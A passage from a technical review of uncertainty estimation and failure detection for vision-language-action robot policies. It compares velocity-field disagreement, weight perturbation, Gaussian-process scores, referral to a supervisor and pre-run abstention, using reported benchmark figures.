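The corruptions in these tests were chosen without regard to the score. An adversary can instead look for a change to the image that causes a wrong action while keeping the score low. High dimension makes this easier because many tiny changes can add up.

Small deliberate changes to an input can move an uncertainty score much further than random changes of the same size. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the score adds them up with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancel and move the score by about 0.01. If every change lowers the score, the total is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as much. Deep networks aren't linear, but they are often approximately linear over small changes. Therefore, a score that works well under random noise hasn't been shown to withstand deliberate changes.

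A gate makes the adversary's task harder because the same image must mislead both the policy and the score. The extra difficulty is small if both use the same features. An independent sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance to obstacles, is a stronger safeguard because changing the camera image doesn't affect it.

The same problem can arise without an adversary whenever a robot chooses actions for their low uncertainty. Lütjens and colleagues' controller compares 11 headings and favors those on which its networks agree. If all 11 are equally uncertain and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.6 standard deviations too low. The controller therefore tends to pick the heading whose uncertainty it underestimates most. A policy trained to avoid disagreement, as in Brantley and colleagues' method, searches far more possibilities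 and can end up in states where the networks are all wrong in the same way. Checking the chosen action with networks that weren't used to choose it removes the bias from picking the lowest estimate, but it catches shared errors only if the new networks don't make them too.

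## Tests on vision-language-action robot policies

Unlike an image classifier, a VLA policy outputs hundreds of numbers at once, and many of these policies generate them from random noise, so the same scene can lead to different actions. Most tests of uncertainty scores on VLA policies date from 2026.

### From random noise to a chunk of actions

SmolVLA, a small policy that appears in several of these tests, receives two camera images, a written instruction and the state of the robot's arm. A pretrained vision-language network turns these inputs into features. A second network, the action expert, uses the features to turn random noise into a chunk of 50 actions, each made of seven numbers.

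It does this by flow matching, in ten steps. For a single steering command, let x be the partly generated command, s the fraction of the process completed, and â the final command the network expects from there. The network's velocity is

v = (â − x)/(1 − s).

With s = 0.8, x = 0.3 and â = 0.5, the velocity is 1. The next step covers a tenth of the process, so it moves the command to 0.4, and the last step moves it to 0.5.

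At the fork, different noise samples lead to different branches even if the policy has learned both well, while on gravel they might all lead to nearly the same wrong command. The spread of one policy's samples therefore mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. It shows which actions one trained network is likely to produce, but not whether another network trained on the same data would produce different ones.

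Unfamiliar scenes can still affect the sampling process. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) found that the paths from noise to action were almost straight when the next action was clear, and bent when several actions were valid or when the network had to extrapolate. Curvature can therefore warn of failure, but it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is responsible. *LM-X* (2026) trains a policy to predict a variance for its own velocities, and notes that this variance doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty either.

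The spread of sampled actions can be useful if the fallback suits it. In *Look Where It Matters* (2026), the robot takes a closer look at part of the image when its sampled hand movements differ too much. The threshold depends on how well the spread predicts the reduction in error from the closer look.

### Disagreement between velocity fields

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing two policies. Training two large policies from scratch would take too much compute, so they fine-tune one pretrained policy twice, with the data in a different random order each time.

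Comparing the finished actions would give false alarms at the fork, where one policy might happen to go left and the other right. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), instead compares the two policies' velocities for the same partly generated action. It averages

s/(1 − s) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

over the generation steps and several noise samples. Each policy takes a turn at generating the actions.

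If both policies have learned both branches of the fork, their velocities agree throughout and the score is near zero. On a gravel bend, with s = 0.8 and x = 0.3, one policy might predict a final command of 0.5 and the other 0.1. Their velocities are then 1 and −1, so this step contributes 4 × 2² = 16 to the average.

The weights come from a theorem that, for exact velocity fields, the integral of this expression over s equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies' action distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. But VFD can't detect errors that two copies of one pretrained policy may share.

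Römer and colleagues tested VFD as a failure alarm in two simulated settings and on a real arm. On the arm, they added unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, to the background. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. VFD reached 79% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with changes such as new layouts and camera angles, and 73% on the real arm. It averaged 72% over all three settings, compared with 64% for the best alternative, logpZO, which estimates how common an observation is in the training data.

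VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO. If the 81% and the average of 72% cover the same runs, VFD detected about 63% of failures. For a robot that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, these rates would give about 6 detected failures and 17 false alarms.

Computing VFD increased the time per decision on the real robot by 53%. Using four policies instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the robot from 73% to 78%, but each decision took about two and a half times as long as without VFD. The least resource-intensive version replaced the second policy with a copy of the first that had random noise added to its weights. It reached 68%, only two points below two trained policies with the same small number of samples.

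### Small random changes to the weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, develop this cheaper approach. They make four altered copies of a trained policy by adding a small random matrix to some of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + (σ/√d) ABᵀ.

Here σ sets the size of the change, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. All five versions start from the same noise, so differences between their actions come only from the weights. The score is the variance of the actions, averaged over the last five decisions. If the training data firmly constrain an action, small changes to the weights should hardly affect it. The robot always executes the original policy's actions.

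The main comparison had two conditions, one that varied the weights and kept the noise fixed, and one that did the reverse. The policy, π₀.₅, attempted 6,000 runs on LIBERO-PRO with moved objects, new surroundings or altered objects. The average AUROC, here the chance that a failed run receives a higher uncertainty score than a successful one, was 0.87 with varied weights and 0.81 with varied noise. Varying the weights did better in all 12 parts of the test. But 0.81 is still far above chance (0.5), so sample spread evidently contains information about failure even if it mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

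The method requires no further training, but the user has to choose σ. The best value was 0.6 for π₀.₅ in simulation and 0.1 for a version fine-tuned on a real arm. On that arm, a σ of 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose the real-robot value using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so the method still required examples of failure.

In the real-robot test, the arm had learned to put a green cup in a box and then received a black one. Random network distillation applied to the policy's features did best, with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for weight perturbation. In simulation, weight perturbation did better than random network distillation, which scored 0.74. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may predict failure better when the robot has only one task. The difference is uncertain because the real-robot test had only 20 failures.

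### A Gaussian process on a frozen policy's features

Both kinds of disagreement require running several versions of the policy. Keller and colleagues instead compute Gaussian process variance from the features of one trained policy, which they leave unchanged. Fitting the Gaussian process takes one pass over the demonstrations and one matrix factorisation.

Two distance-based scores were tested on SmolVLA. The context score uses features of the images and instruction, plus the arm's state. The decoder score uses 480 features from the action expert, taken at the ninth of ten generation steps, with generation always starting from the same noise. Because the decoder features are computed closer to the final action, their distances should better reflect what matters for choosing it.

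Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes with the context score, 8.9 with the decoder score and 38.8 with VFD. VFD also required training the second policy.

The main test used LIBERO-10, the ten long household tasks in LIBERO. Keller and colleagues trained a policy on 1,437 demonstrations, which covered 30 other tasks but only three of these ten. They evaluated it before and after ten rounds of fine-tuning, each using five randomly chosen demonstrations from the ten tasks. A second policy of the same design, trained on all 40 tasks, stood in for a human supervisor. Both policies ran three times from each of 50 starting situations per task. The supervisor succeeded in about 80% of runs, while the policy being tested succeeded in 24% before fine-tuning and about 50% after.

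### The referral curve

The first measure is a rank correlation between each task's average uncertainty and its success rate, with the sign reversed so that 1 is best. It shows whether uncertainty is higher on more difficult tasks, but not whether asking for help would improve the result.

Referral measures this second property. Suppose the system hands the fraction q of situations with the highest scores to the supervisor. If pᵢ and sᵢ are the two policies' success rates in situation i, the combined success rate is

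A(q) = average of pᵢ + average of (sᵢ − pᵢ) over all situations, counting only referred ones as nonzero.

Plotting A(q) for every q gives the referral curve. A small invented example has four situations:

| Situation | Policy | Supervisor | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Without help, the average success rate is 60%. Referring the first situation to the supervisor raises it to 75%, and referring one at random raises it to 63.75% on average. A score that picks the third situation correctly identifies one where the policy often fails, but the average stays at 60% because the supervisor fails there just as often.

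Keller and colleagues summarise the whole curve with a single score, which is its area above random referral divided by the same area for a perfect ranking by gain. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They calculate the score across all situations together and again within each task, where knowing which tasks are hard doesn't help.

### A simple count of demonstrations

In the table, the task correlation and overall referral are averages over the two stages, and the two within-task measures come from the second stage. The "Gaussian fit" score also uses two policies. It fits a Gaussian distribution to their combined samples and measures the entropy of that distribution.

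| Score | Task correlation | Referral, all situations | Referral within tasks | Failure AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context score | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Decoder score | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian fit | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Demonstration count | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row ranks tasks by how many demonstrations of each the policy trained on, instead of using a learned score. It matches or beats every learned score on the first two measures. Its within-task values are at chance because the count is the same for every situation in a task.

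At the first stage, the policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the three tasks it had seen and almost always failed on the other seven. A score could therefore do well just by separating seen tasks from unseen ones. This has some practical value, since a task the robot has never encountered has no demonstrations to count. But it doesn't help the robot predict whether a particular attempt at a familiar task will fail.

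On that question, all the learned scores did poorly. The decoder score did best, with an AUROC of 0.61 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.66). The scores did poorly partly because outcomes depend on chance. At the second stage, about 44% of the variation in success was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no score computed before the run could predict. Keller and colleagues estimated how informative a single observed outcome is by ranking situations by the supervisor's gain in one run and testing that ranking on the other two. This gave a within-task referral value of 0.27, so the decoder score's value of 0.11 is weak but not negligible.

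The count also helps explain why sample spread sometimes appears to measure missing knowledge. Before the extra demonstrations, the entropy of one policy's sampled actions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, that correlation had fallen to 0.21, while VFD's was 0.82.

### Changed cameras, instructions and scenes

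The standard starting situations in LIBERO-10 differ little within a task, so Keller and colleagues changed them. For these tests, they trained new policies on demonstrations of all ten tasks. The supervisor's training also included altered inputs for which the demonstrated actions were still correct, such as paraphrased instructions or a blank wrist-camera image.

Within-task referral improved to 0.46 for the decoder score and 0.40 for both the context score and VFD. The decoder score's advantage over VFD was small but consistent (95% interval 0.03 to 0.10). Failure AUROC rose to between 0.75 and 0.79.

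Referral helped most where the supervisor had learned to handle the change. With the wrist camera blacked out, the first policy never succeeded and the supervisor succeeded in 50% of runs. With strongly paraphrased instructions, the rates were 13% and 58%. This setup favours referral, because the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of changes used in the test. A helper who had never dealt with a blacked-out camera might not do better than the policy.

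Detection and harm often differed:

- Mild image noise raised the scores based on the wrist camera without any observed loss of success.
- Moving the workspace camera was easy to detect, but it hurt both policies about equally, so referral gained little.
- When an object partly hid the target, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the first policy.
- Some scene changes that the decoder score detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

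The context score also did no better than chance at detecting a 3 cm error in the reported position of the robot's hand (AUROC 0.50). The error changed only a few of the score's 2,888 inputs, much like the brick on the road. A separate Gaussian process that used only the arm's state detected it every time. But scores that used only one type of input failed when the instruction named objects that were absent from the scene, because the sentence and the scene were each familiar. The decoder score detected every mismatch.

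Keller and colleagues propose using separate scores for each input to help choose a fallback, but they haven't tested this. A high wrist-camera score might prompt someone to check the lens, and a high instruction score might prompt them to rephrase the request.

The evidence comes from one small policy, one simulated benchmark and three training seeds. The referral results are calculations from separate runs, in which each policy started from the same situation and worked alone. Nobody handed over control while an arm was moving, so the results don't include the time a person needs to take over or the risk that the arm has already knocked something over.

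### Refusing before the first movement

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, built a system that can keep the robot from starting a run. Before each run, it compares the policy's image and instruction features with a mixture of three Gaussian distributions fitted to earlier runs. A small network then uses the distance to the nearest Gaussian to choose whether to act, think or abstain. If it chooses to think, a vision-language model describes the scene, the system adds this description to the instruction, and the network chooses again. The robot then starts only if the network chooses to act.

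The small network learns from successful and failed runs, so the system is partly a failure detector trained on outcomes. SAFE, by Gu and colleagues (2025), uses outcomes more directly by training a classifier on the policy's internal features to predict whether a run will fail. Like ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, the classifier needs recorded failures.

Izzo and colleagues compared the two methods and logpZO on the VLA policy π₀. On LIBERO-PRO, the balanced accuracy was 94% for their system, 90% for SAFE and 75% for logpZO. As with the demonstration count, much of this result comes from recognising the category of situation, because some kinds of change almost always caused failure. π₀ succeeded in about 4% of runs with moved objects and 6% with a changed task, but in about 85% with reworded instructions. Based on the reported success rates, a rule that refused every run with moved objects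 or a changed task would have a balanced accuracy of about 82%.

They also ran 90 trials on a real arm: 30 with familiar tasks, 30 with familiar tasks among unseen objects, and 30 with unknown objects or ambiguous instructions. The system allowed every run in the first group and refused 15 in the second and 25 in the third. By the researchers' count, 34 of these 40 refusals prevented a failure.

Random refusals within each group would have done almost as well. Without the system, the policy failed in 19 of 30 runs in the second group and 28 of 30 in the third, so refusing 15 and 25 runs at random would have prevented about 33 failures on average. The system helped mainly by distinguishing the three groups. The thinking step may also have helped, since all 15 runs the system allowed in the second group succeeded, 11 of them after extra reasoning.

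### Alarms compared with interventions

The table compares four detectors. The percentages are not directly comparable across studies, because the policies and the mix of easy and hard runs differ.

| Detector | Shift | Result | False alarms in successful runs | Time of decision | Real-robot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | Changed layouts and cameras; new background objects | Balanced accuracy 79%; 73% | 19% on average | During the run | Alarms scored only |
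| Weight perturbation | Moved or altered objects, new surroundings; black cup | AUROC 0.87; 0.86 | 5% limit, familiar conditions only | After 56%; 51% of the run | Recorded inputs scored afterwards |
| SAFE, in Izzo's comparison | LIBERO-PRO | Balanced accuracy 90% | 11% | During the run | None in this comparison |
| Feature density | LIBERO-PRO; unseen objects and instructions | Balanced accuracy 94%; 34 of 40 refusals correct | 8% in simulation | Before the run | Robot refused to start |

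Of these four, only the feature-density system changed what a real robot did. It made its decision before the arm moved, so it can't respond to problems later in the run. The alarms that operate during a run could respond, but these tests didn't measure what would happen if the robot stopped or a person took over when an alarm went off.

The warning times also don't establish whether the alarms came early enough to prevent failure. In the failures it detected, weight perturbation raised its alarm 56% of the way through the run on average. But a failed run can continue until a time limit, long after the decisive mistake. If an arm drops a cup after 5 seconds and keeps trying until a 20-second limit, an alarm at 56% comes about 6 seconds after the drop. A more useful measure would be the time between the alarm and the last moment when a fallback could still prevent the failure.

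R2-VLA tested takeovers during a run, but only in simulation and with another trained policy as the expert. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) describe a system that can pause a real robot when the policy's internal features are too far from those in normal runs. The system also samples several actions and executes the one with the smallest predicted deviation from the expert. Its conformal correction adds the same amount to every prediction, so it doesn't affect which action the system executes. Lyu and colleagues claim a guarantee only for conditions similar to those during calibration.

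### Familiar requests that a robot should decline

An uncertainty score can be low for an instruction that the robot shouldn't carry out. If the demonstrations include many metal bowls and many dishes going into a microwave, for example, every score described here may be low for a request to heat a metal bowl, and two policies may agree closely on how to do it. Declining the request requires judging the consequences of the task, but the scores measure only how well the training data support the movements.

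Keller and colleagues also tested negation by changing an instruction to include "do not" during a run. VFD distinguished the changed runs from unchanged ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. The context score reached 0.83, but it responds to unusual wording, not to the meaning of the prohibition. If the training data contained many such sentences, the score could fall even if the policy had not learned to obey them.

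A language model that plans the robot's actions could check the request before the VLA policy starts. But the planner might approve a task it should decline, and the policy could then carry it out with a low uncertainty score at every step. KnowNo's calibrated questions help when a request has several plausible interpretations, but they don't establish that the chosen task is safe or possible.
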